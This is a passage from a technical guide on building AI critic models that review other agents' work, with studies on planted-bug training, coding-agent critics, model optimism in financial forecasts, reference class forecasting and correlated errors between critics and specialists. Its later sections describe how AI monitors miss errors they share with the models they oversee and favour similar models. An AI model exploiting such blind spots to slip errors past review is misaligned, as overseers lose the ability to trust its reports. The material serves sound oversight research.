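Telling the critic it may leave the work alone doesn't reliably replace such a rule. When Ali added explicit options to retain, replace or escalate, one model kept all 48 correct proposals and the other replaced all 48. For revenue projections, it would be reasonable to let a coded currency check block the work, but treat an objection to the growth rate as advice until someone has looked at the evidence.

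### CriticGPT: training on planted bugs

Most critics are general-purpose models given a written prompt. Training a model for criticism requires many examples of errors whose locations are known. To get these examples for CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

1. A contractor edited the code to add a subtle bug and described it as if reporting it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
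2. Contractors rated and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made it easier to tell which critiques had found it.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these ratings.
4. Further training adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method also used to train ChatGPT.

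A search procedure then controlled how thorough the critic was. It generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length setting × number of passages criticised

A higher length setting favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. Builders can change this balance without retraining the critic. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for producing training data.

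CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made itself. People had already noticed all the mistakes in the second set, so those were easier for people to find. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that a critic's score on planted errors will hold for natural ones.

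The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

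Planting the bugs seems to have been important, because critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse. The researchers attribute this to contractors agreeing less about critiques when there was no known bug to look for. They also estimated that a larger ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match the trained critic's catch rate. But the code samples were short, usually a single file, and the rate of invented bugs remained high.

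### A small critic for coding agents

Gandhi and colleagues trained a critic to work alongside coding agents as they fix reported bugs in real software, a task of up to 150 steps. Every five or ten steps, the critic checks the record so far for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating steps, misunderstanding the problem and checking the work inadequately. It marks whether each error is present and, if so, writes one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. The critic, which is not allowed to suggest code, then rates the run as "on track", "needs correction" or "critical intervention required" and adds a sentence or two of guidance.

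In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote critiques of agents' work on 500 training tasks, and two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), learned to imitate them. In a sample, 67% of Opus's critiques gave guidance that was both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. In the second stage, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote ten critiques at a time, a judge model picked the best and the worst, and training made critiques like the best one more likely.

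The table gives the percentage of 500 tasks that each agent solved alone and with the 4-billion-parameter critic, before and after both stages of training.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
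| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

All six agents improved with the trained critic. The largest of these gains, 16.0 points, came from pairing GLM-4.7-Flash with the 8-billion-parameter model. The figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers tested review intervals of five and ten steps and report the better result for each pairing.

Both versions of the critic had a list of error categories, so a list alone wasn't enough. In a closer look at the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, 330 of its 354 detections were for inadequate checking, and it usually advised running the test script. This sometimes interrupted agents that would otherwise have corrected themselves.

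The study also shows why builders need to check how much of the solution comes from the critic. With Opus itself as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of tasks when the guidance was general and 40.6% when it could include specific code and commands. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks reviewed every five steps with specific guidance, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic. In those cases, much of the benefit came from a stronger model writing the solution. The experiments scored finished tasks, so they don't show how often the critic's error reports were right.

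### Opera: checking the critic's notes before the agent sees them

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an untrained critic but gives its reviews more structure. The critic reviews a coding agent's work at regular intervals and also when the agent repeats itself, hits an error or claims to have finished. It either lets the agent continue or reports one problem, which must belong to one of nine types. Each type has a written contract specifying when it applies, what evidence it needs, what correction the critic may request, what would resolve the problem and which problems it excludes, so that no two types cover the same fault.

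A separate call to the critic model then audits each proposed objection. The audit checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether the correction is necessary and whether the proposed test could settle the matter. It can accept or reject the objection but can't rewrite it. Only one objection can be open at a time, and it closes only after a second audit confirms that the problem is gone. The advice may change before then, but the criterion for resolving the problem stays the same.

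In one case, an agent had to write a function that returns the ID of a built-in mailbox and the word "custom" for any other. The agent's code compared the ID with the mailboxes' names, so it could never recognise a built-in one. The critic's note required that the input "0" return "0" and that a user-defined ID return "custom". The agent corrected the code but tested a separate copy of the logic, so the critic kept the note open until the agent had run the actual function. The agent completed the task with the critic but failed it in all three runs without one.

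The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three coding benchmarks. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B and the critic was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Setup | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| Four other critic designs | 68.9–71.9 | 77.3–78.7 | 36.6–39.5 |
| Opera | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |
| Opera without the audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |

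Opera leads the best of the other designs by 0.6 to 1.9 points, but its own results typically varied by 2 to 4 points from run to run, so the order of the designs is uncertain. The gains over using no critic are more convincing, at least on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Across four agents, the largest gains on the three benchmarks were 12.4, 15.0 and 8.9 points. The weakest agent solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without a critic.

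Without the audits, Opera lost about half of its gain on DeepSWE and about two-thirds on Terminal-Bench, where it fell below all four rival designs. So carefully defined problem types weren't enough to make the critic's objections reliable. A builder with time for only one improvement might gain more from having a second call check each objection than from further refining the list of problem types.

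### Does a list make the critic overlook everything else?

The main objection to a targeted critic is that it may miss an obvious failure that isn't on its list. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, shows that narrow instructions can have this effect. Shin wrote 64 radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated critical finding, such as trapped air compressing the lung. Four models reported the critical finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases. In a smaller test of other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also left it out nearly every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases.

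These models, though, were asked to report on a nodule, and in a sense they did. A critic with a list of failure modes is looking for errors, so it may be more likely to mention one that isn't on the list.

Shin also tested review by a second model as a remedy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had reported only 48% of the critical findings under the nodule instruction, checked another model's reports on 24 cases for omitted critical findings. It recovered all 24. On 24 similar cases with no such finding, it raised three false alerts. Shin calls this an open-ended critic, but its instruction specified the kind of failure (omission) and left only the content open. The result is therefore better evidence for a broad second check than for telling a critic to "be critical".

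In another, less direct test, Sun and colleagues found that asking for every issue, with a checklist of defect types, led to the human reviewer's correction in 21.83% of cases, against 17.15% when they asked for only the most important issue. But the longer reviews averaged 3.1 comments instead of one, which gave them more chances to be right.

Mei and colleagues removed the code-editing problem types, which accounted for about 80% of the notes this agent received. Opera kept over half of its gain on Terminal-Bench and about four-fifths on DeepSWE. The critic could apparently report many of the same problems under the remaining types, so broad categories may restrict it less than narrow ones. We can't tell from the number of tasks solved which errors the critic stopped catching.

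None of these experiments is decisive. A direct test would run the same critic model with and without the list in its instructions, with the same limit on how many problems it could flag. The work it reviewed would include errors on the list, errors not on it and sound items. If the critic caught fewer of the unlisted errors when it had the list, the objection would be right, and the size of the difference would show how much it matters.

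In the meantime, a builder can run the listed checks and an open review as separate calls, so that the list can't narrow the open review. This requires a second call and produces more false alarms. If the listed checks flag 10% of sound projections and the open review flags 12%, together they could flag as many as 22%. Long lists also produce more false alarms. Ten independent checks that each flag 3% of sound projections will together flag 26% of them. It therefore makes sense to drop checks for rare mistakes that do little harm, and to add a new one when the open review keeps finding the same fault.

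## Checking revenue projections that run too high

The growth check in the previous section compares a projection only with the company's own past. If a company has grown at 30% a year for three years and projects five more, the critic also needs the records of other companies to see how few keep up such a pace. The evidence that language models are optimistic is weaker than it first appears, though a builder might want to tell the critic that they are, so that it expects figures to be too high.

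### Are language models too optimistic?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, business ventures and health. For each scenario they asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. Their score, Skew, measures how far they don't:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

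Suppose a model gives a new shop a 65% chance of surviving its first year and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of closing. The second answer implies a 55% chance of survival, so Skew is 65 − 55, or +10. Cho and Koshiyama count a positive score as optimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores.

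The formula is seriously flawed as a measure of optimism, though, because it simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that gave the shop a 45% chance of surviving and a 65% chance of closing would also score +10, although it expects the shop to fail. A model that answered 90% and 10% would score zero, however poor the shop's real prospects. A positive Skew shows that a model's two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama found that GPT-5.4-mini, on average, gave both good and bad outcomes more than a 50% chance, which they describe as joint inflation, not directional optimism. The count of 14 to 2 is therefore poor evidence that models expect good outcomes. The scenarios also have no real outcomes to compare the answers with.

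In 15 further items, the scenario stated the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, and the inconsistency disappeared in every model. The models only had to repeat the number they were given, so this doesn't show that they would have found the right one themselves. Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its Skew. On this evidence, giving a critic a base rate will help more than warning it about optimism.

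### What models do with financial forecasts

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 freely downloadable models forecast next-quarter earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) from real companies' quarterly reports. On average, the forecasts fell at the 43rd percentile of human analysts' forecasts for the same company, slightly below the middle. About 35% were lower than every analyst's forecast, and 24% were higher than all of them.

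This is weak evidence against a general tendency to forecast too high. A forecast slightly below the analysts' may still be too high. The models were also given a report that came out after the analysts made their forecasts, and the largest model had only 32 billion parameters.

Earnings also differ from revenue, so a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose a company is forecast to earn $10 million, with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million. If revenue comes in at $95 million and the company cuts its costs to $85 million, the earnings forecast was exactly right, but the revenue forecast was about 5% too high.

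A model's optimism about a company can depend on the information it has. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared ChatGPT 4.1 with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in forecasting the share prices and earnings of nearly 5,000 Chinese companies six months ahead. ChatGPT's price forecasts were higher than DeepSeek's by 12.5% of the average actual price, and its forecasts of both prices and earnings were less accurate. The difference between the models vanished when the researchers supplied summaries of Chinese news about each company. There was also no difference for American companies or for made-up companies with Chinese-sounding names, which suggests that ChatGPT lacked information and wasn't simply optimistic about China. ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose good news had appeared mainly in Chinese sources.

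Models also adopt opinions they find in their sources. In Hu and Zhao's *Fin-Bias* (2026), models read 8,868 analyst reports on companies and rated each company bullish, neutral or bearish. The analysts had rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 0.3% bearish. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the sentence stating the analyst's rating was removed, and 94.6% of the time when it was included. Models also moved towards false ratings that the researchers had inserted. When the real rating was visible, the models' ratings matched later share returns about 33% of the time, no better than the analysts' own.

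A critic that reads the specialist's projection before forming its own view could be drawn towards it in the same way. To prevent this, the critic can work out a plausible range from the accounts and comparable companies before it sees the projection. Anchoring the critic on other people's forecasts instead is risky. When Wang and colleagues made their models start from the analysts' average and adjust it, more of the forecasts fell within the analysts' range, but the average error increased.

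The study closest to revenue projections is Graham, Harvey and Jha's *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026). They asked GPT-5.4 to answer a survey as the chief financial officer of a particular company and compared its answers with the real officer's. Its forecasts explained 7% of the variation in the officers' expected revenue growth. It was slightly less optimistic than the officers about the American economy (56.6 against 60.1 on a 100-point scale). The study doesn't test whether the model or the officers were right about revenue.

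No published study appears to compare language models' revenue projections with the revenue companies later reported and record whether the errors run high or low. Other work shows that models are weak at this kind of forecasting, which isn't the same as being optimistic. *FinDeepForecast* (2026) tested 13 systems on events that hadn't happened yet, and they had particular trouble predicting the precise figures that companies and statistical agencies publish regularly. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, all 24 agents were better at building a financial model than at choosing its assumptions. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4 out of 100 overall, compared with 66.0 for junior analysts and 88.3 for senior ones.

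*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) compared next-quarter revenue forecasts by people at 6,594 mostly small American businesses with payment records. The forecasts were 16% too high on average, and only 18% of them came within 10% of the actual figure. A specialist agent that learned from business plans and company presentations might have picked up the same habit, but the way to find out is to check the signed errors of its own past projections.

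### Telling a model to be less optimistic

Even if a specialist's revenue projections are too high, telling it to be more pessimistic is a poor correction. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of instruction with a change to the model's internal workings. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, read 2.1 million Reuters news alerts and classified each as good or bad for the company's share price. Without any intervention, it classified 67.6% of them as good.

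The researchers changed the model internally using a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that separates a language model's internal activity into features that each correspond roughly to one concept. They could then turn a single feature up or down without changing the prompt. Turning down a feature for positive sentiment gradually reduced the percentage of "good" answers to 58.4%. The stocks that the model still called good had higher average returns than the group it had called good before, and a trading strategy based on its answers did slightly better.

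When the researchers instead added an instruction to be less optimistic, the share of "good" answers fell to 0.2% or less, and the trading strategy lost much of its value. The model had stopped distinguishing good news from bad. Larger and newer models may respond less abruptly, and classifying headlines is a different task from reviewing a projection. Most builders can't copy the internal method because they use a model through a commercial service that doesn't expose the model's internal features.

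Correcting a bias also leaves the forecasts scattered, as in the earlier example of ten invented forecasts. Bloom and colleagues offered some business owners up to $400 for an accurate forecast. At the highest reward, average optimism fell by about three quarters, but each additional $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points. Most of the inaccuracy came from errors specific to each business, so a useful critic has to identify which projections are too high.

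### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view starts from the case's own plans, strengths and likely obstacles. One who takes the outside view ignores most of those details and looks at how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman's own example is a school textbook he helped write in the 1970s. Each member of the team estimated how long it would take, and their answers centred on about two years. He then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The book took eight years. The expert had known this history but hadn't used it in his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. A language model may likewise have read a great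 deal about how quickly companies grow without using it in a projection, so the check has to include an explicit step that compares the projection with actual growth rates.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this idea into reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of past cases similar to the new one (the reference class).
2. Record the full spread of their outcomes, including the failures.
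3. See where the new forecast falls in that spread, and adjust it if there is no good evidence that this case is different.

Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for Britain's Department for Transport applied the method to costs. Past rail projects had overrun so much that planners had to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance. The spread of past outcomes can therefore be used to set a range as well as to correct a single estimate.

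Such comparisons are already part of good financial practice. Under the marking scheme in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, the work should include an explicit section that checks the results against industry benchmarks or comparable companies. For a model of a company's operations, the figures to check include growth.

Michael Mauboussin and colleagues at the bank Credit Suisse compiled base rates for sales growth in *The Base Rate Book* (2016). It groups companies by their starting sales and tabulates how fast they grew over one, three, five and ten years. Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok found in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003) that few companies sustained high growth. Both works cover companies listed on stock exchanges, so they are a rough guide at best to a small private one. A team with access to a database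 of company accounts can compile base rates from more similar companies.

### A worked example: $50 million growing at 30%

In this invented case, a software company has revenue of $50 million, and the specialist projects growth of 30% a year for five years. Revenue would then reach about $186 million, compared with about $81 million at 10% a year. Under the higher projection, revenue would grow by $43 million in the fifth year, nearly as much as the company's total revenue today.

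The critic's code searches a database for software companies that had revenue between $25 million and $100 million at least five years ago. It finds 400 and calculates how each one grew over the following five years. These figures are also invented:

| Growth per year over five years | $50 million would become | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue fell, or the company failed | Less than $50 million | 120 |
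| 0–10% | $50–81 million | 140 |
| 10–20% | $81–124 million | 84 |
| 20–30% | $124–186 million | 40 |
| More than 30% | More than $186 million | 16 |

Only 16 of the 400, or 4%, grew faster than the specialist's projection. But if this company has already been growing at 30%, a fair comparison would use companies that were also growing quickly at the start. Of those 50 companies, 8, or 16%, kept growing at more than 30%. This group is more relevant but much smaller, so its result is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

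The choice of reference class is the main weakness of the method. A specialist, or a critic biased toward agreeing with it, could keep narrowing the group until it contained only successes. The builder should therefore write the selection rule before anyone sees the projection and have code apply it. The builder should also report the result for both the broad and the narrow group, so the analyst knows if the two lead to different verdicts.

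The group must also include companies that no longer exist. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% discussed survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only the survivors. If 80 of the 400 companies had failed and the database had dropped them, the median growth rate would appear to be about 9% a year when it was really about 6%. Acquired companies are harder to handle because their revenue is absorbed into the buyer's accounts. Some sold because they were struggling and others because they were thriving, so the critic should report how many companies were acquired.

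As in the growth check, ordinary code should do the counting. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* found only limited evidence that language models improve numerical extrapolation.

### Price, volume and market share

A base rate can show that a projection is unusual but not that it is wrong, since 8 of the 50 fast-growing companies did succeed. To find out whether this one has a good case, the critic can break the projection into assumptions that it can test separately:

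revenue = price × number of customers

number of customers = size of the market × market share

Suppose the company has 100,000 customers who each pay $500 a year, in a market of one million customers. The specialist assumes that prices will rise by 3% a year and the market will grow by 5% a year. The critic can then calculate what the revenue figure requires:

| | Today | After five years at 10% | After five years at 30% |
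|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 million | $81 million | $186 million |
| Price per customer | $500 | $580 | $580 |
| Customers | 100,000 | 139,000 | 320,000 |
| Size of the market | 1,000,000 | 1,276,000 | 1,276,000 |
| Market share | 10% | 10.9% | 25.1% |

At 10% growth, the company roughly keeps its place in the market. At 30%, it has to raise its share from a tenth to a quarter, which nobody reading a row of growth rates would notice. The critic can now look for evidence on each assumption:

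- For price, it compares the assumed increases with past ones and with the terms of existing contracts.
- For volume, it checks whether the company plans to hire enough staff and build enough capacity to serve 320,000 customers.
- For market share, it asks which competitors would lose customers, and whether any company in this market has gained 15 points in five years.

An objection to a specific weak assumption is also easier to answer than "growth looks high". If the company has signed a distribution agreement that will bring in 150,000 customers, the specialist can cite it. If the market is twice as large as the specialist assumed, the required share falls to about 13%, which largely answers the objection about market share.

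When checking a revenue projection, the critic should read the original documents rather than a summary. Kong and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to make neutral or negative text more positive when they summarise it. A summary of an earnings call might leave out the one remark about customers cancelling.

### Returning a range

Even good analysts disagree about revenue, so the critic shouldn't replace the specialist's figure with a single figure of its own. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* compared different professionals' forecasts for the same company. Forecasts of next year's revenue were within 5% of each other in only 47% of 43 comparisons, and within 15% in 60%. The differences would probably be larger over five years.

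The range should come from the reference class, not from the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's forecasts of share returns were too optimistic on average but understated the largest gains, so its ranges were too narrow. The business owners in the study by Bloom and colleagues also gave ranges that were too narrow, implying about half the true variance.

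Suppose the middle half of the 50 fast-growing companies grew by between 6% and 23% a year, with a median of 14%. For a company starting at $50 million, that gives a range of $67 million to $141 million, with a median of $96 million. The critic would report this range, note that the $186 million projection exceeds what 84% of comparable companies achieved, and identify which of the three assumptions lacks evidence. A reasonable rule would be to object only if the projection is above the range and at least one of its assumptions has no support.

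Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine the two views in a single estimate, for users who need one:

corrected growth = class average + weight × (projected growth − class average)

The weight is between 0 and 1 and depends on how well such projections have distinguished fast-growing companies from slow ones in the past. At 0 the projection adds nothing to the base rate, and at 1 it needs no correction. In the ten invented forecasts used earlier to illustrate bias, each additional percentage point of forecast growth went with only about 0.4 points of additional actual growth. With a weight of 0.4 and the median in place of the average, the corrected rate is 14% + 0.4 × (30% − 14%), or 20.4% a year, which gives revenue of about $127 million. But ten forecasts are far too few to set the weight, because they are consistent with anything from 0 to about 0.9.

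### Why a critic that always objects is useless

If a specialist usually projects too high, a critic can be right most of the time without reading the projections. Suppose 70 of 100 old projections were too high and 30 were sound. A critic that always answers "too high" is right about 70 of them, which may look respectable, but its Youden's J is zero and it doesn't help an analyst decide which projections to fix. A critic that flags 49 of the 70 high ones and 6 of the 30 sound ones misses more errors, but 89% of its flags are right and its J is 0.5.

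A critic can have a low overall false alarm rate and still reject most sound high forecasts. Suppose it reviews 100 sound projections, of which 90 show modest growth and 10 show fast growth. If it flags 2 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, its overall false alarm rate is 10%, but its rate for high forecasts is 80%. Builders should therefore report the rate for high forecasts separately. They should also test the critic on enough sound high forecasts, since one that raised no false alarms on 30 could still have a true rate of nearly 10%.

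Old projections that came true can serve as test cases, but luck affects which ones do. A company can hit an unsupported target because a competitor collapsed, and a well-supported projection can fail because of a recession. The critic's training data may also include the outcomes, as can happen when the specialist is tested on old accounts. Kong and colleagues point out that even a search restricted to old documents can reveal the outcomes, because publishers edit pages without changing their dates and search engines rank pages using later information.

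Matched pairs avoid much of the difficulty. The builder takes one set of accounts with a 30% projection and prepares versions that differ in a single respect:

| Change to the file | What the critic should do |
|---|---|
| Add signed contracts that cover most of the extra revenue | Withdraw the objection |
| State that the largest of those contracts has been cancelled | Object again |
| Add a sentence saying that management is confident | Keep the objection |
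| Lower the projection to 10% and leave out the contracts | Raise no objection |
| Lower the projection to 2% although the contracts remain | Not call it too high |

A critic that always objects fails the first, fourth and fifth tests. The third is worth including because background details can move a model's estimates a lot. In OptimismBench, one favourable or unfavourable sentence, such as whether a founder had industry experience, moved GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. Experience is at least relevant to a founder's chances, but management's confidence is very weak evidence, because companies that publish ambitious projections nearly always express it.

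### Why a pessimistic model is no substitute for base rates

Choosing a critic model that leans towards pessimism, such as one of the two Claude models with negative scores, may seem simpler, but it can undercorrect large errors and add errors to sound projections. If the critic takes 8 percentage points off every growth rate, the 30% projection becomes 22%, which still leads to revenue of $135 million, near the top of the range for comparable companies. A sound projection of 10% becomes 2%, and expected revenue drops from $81 million to $55 million.

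A negative Skew also doesn't mean that a model judges better. Cho and Koshiyama found that Claude Sonnet's score came almost entirely from low estimates for good outcomes, which they describe as a bias of its own, not as realism. The direction of the bias can also change with the question. In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, all the models leaned towards the positive when rating the importance of opportunities and risks, but six leaned towards caution when rating how strongly they would recommend going ahead. A critic that reviews a spreadsheet does neither kind of rating, so its score on probability questions is a poor guide to how it will behave.

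A model's lean can also change between versions. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. That training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models they tested and raised it in all four Llama models. An update to the model could therefore make a pessimistic critic lenient even if its instructions stayed the same, but it would not change the count of 8 companies in 50.

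## When the critic makes the same mistakes as the specialist

A critic can have clear instructions on what to check and the right documents and still accept an error, because it would have made the same one. Suppose a company's revenue grew by 9% last year, mostly because it bought a competitor. The specialist misses the note about the purchase and projects 9% growth a year. A critic running on the same model reads the same accounts, misses the same note and approves the projection.

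Language models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They learn from much of the same public text, so they can all pick up habits that are common there, such as assuming last year's growth will continue. Developers then train them in similar ways to be helpful assistants. A model also tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own, so the critic can accept the specialist's reasoning even when it leads to a wrong answer. Both models may also miss a detail simply because it is easy for anyone to miss, such as a note on page 80 of the accounts.

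### What shared errors do to the catch rate

If 20 of 100 projections are wrong and the critic misses 30% of those, 6 errors get through. If half of the errors are shared, and the critic misses 80% of the shared ones and still misses 30% of the others, 8 shared errors and 3 others get through, or 11 in total. The critic's catch rate falls from 70% to 45%. If all 20 errors were shared, 16 would get through.

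A builder could easily expect 6 and get 11. The 30% might come from a test on planted errors or on another model's errors, few of which the critic would share with the specialist. Han (2026) therefore argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that any such measurement has to use the specialist's own mistakes.

Repeating the review helps less than it seems to. If each review caught 45% of whatever errors remained, few would survive five reviews. But the first review removes mostly unshared errors, so the later ones face a harder set:

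| Reviews | Errors left if each review caught 45% | Errors actually left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

After three reviews, about 95% of the remaining errors are shared ones. The right-hand column is also based on each review having an independent 20% chance of catching a shared error. If the critic can never catch some of these errors, more reviews won't remove them.

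In an example from Han's general theory, half of the answers are correct to begin with, each review misses 30% of errors on average, and the reviews' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five reviews, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as if the reviews were independent. Han calculated these figures rather than measuring them, and assumed that the critic never rejects correct answers. If it does, extra reviews can eventually increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because they may remove correct answers faster than the errors the critic repeatedly misses.

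When a critic makes the same mistakes as the specialist, its own records won't show it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check a small model's answers to school maths problems while they repeatedly retrained the small model on corrections. Throughout the retraining, the critic's verdicts implied that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

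### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
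|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random figures are a low baseline. People who write multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers, and two models with nothing in common might still choose the same one, so shared training can't explain the whole gap.

Kim and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much several factors contribute to models agreeing when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, the models' accuracy made much more difference than whether they came from the same company. The regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure is about 62% if they come from the same company, and about 74% if they come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.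 On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same underlying architecture added 7.6.

Choosing a critic from a different developer also doesn't guarantee that it is a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

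These percentages leave out how often the critic errs, so none of them is a critic's miss rate. Suppose the specialist gets 20 of 100 problems wrong, and the critic checks by solving every problem itself. If the critic also gets 12 of those 20 wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the specialist's, it will wrongly confirm about 7 of the specialist's errors. A more capable critic might get only 5 of the 20 wrong. Even if 74% of those answers matched, it would wrongly confirm only about 4.

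### Measuring similarity

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that adjusts for this, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with chance agreement, but defines both terms differently. Observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to every option. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options.

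In a simplified example, two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model is certain of its choices and gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 10. Observed agreement is 78%. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 65.3%, so CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.37. If the models had chosen different wrong answers on all 10, observed agreement would be 70% and CAPA would be 0.13. A measure that recorded only whether each answer was right would give the same result in both cases.

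Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, similarity and score were still correlated for all nine judges, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

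In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of critics can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

These studies show correlations. To test whether similarity causes the leniency, someone would have to make a model less similar to a specialist while keeping its ability the same, and nobody did. The studies also measured similarity mostly on multiple-choice questions. A revenue projection can go wrong in many more ways than a question with three wrong options, so two models may be less likely to produce exactly the same wrong figure, though they could still make the same faulty assumption.

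### Reviewing one's own work, a relative's or a stranger's

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Lu and colleagues call the first term precision, but it describes the critic's approvals, whereas precision in the earlier examples described its flags.

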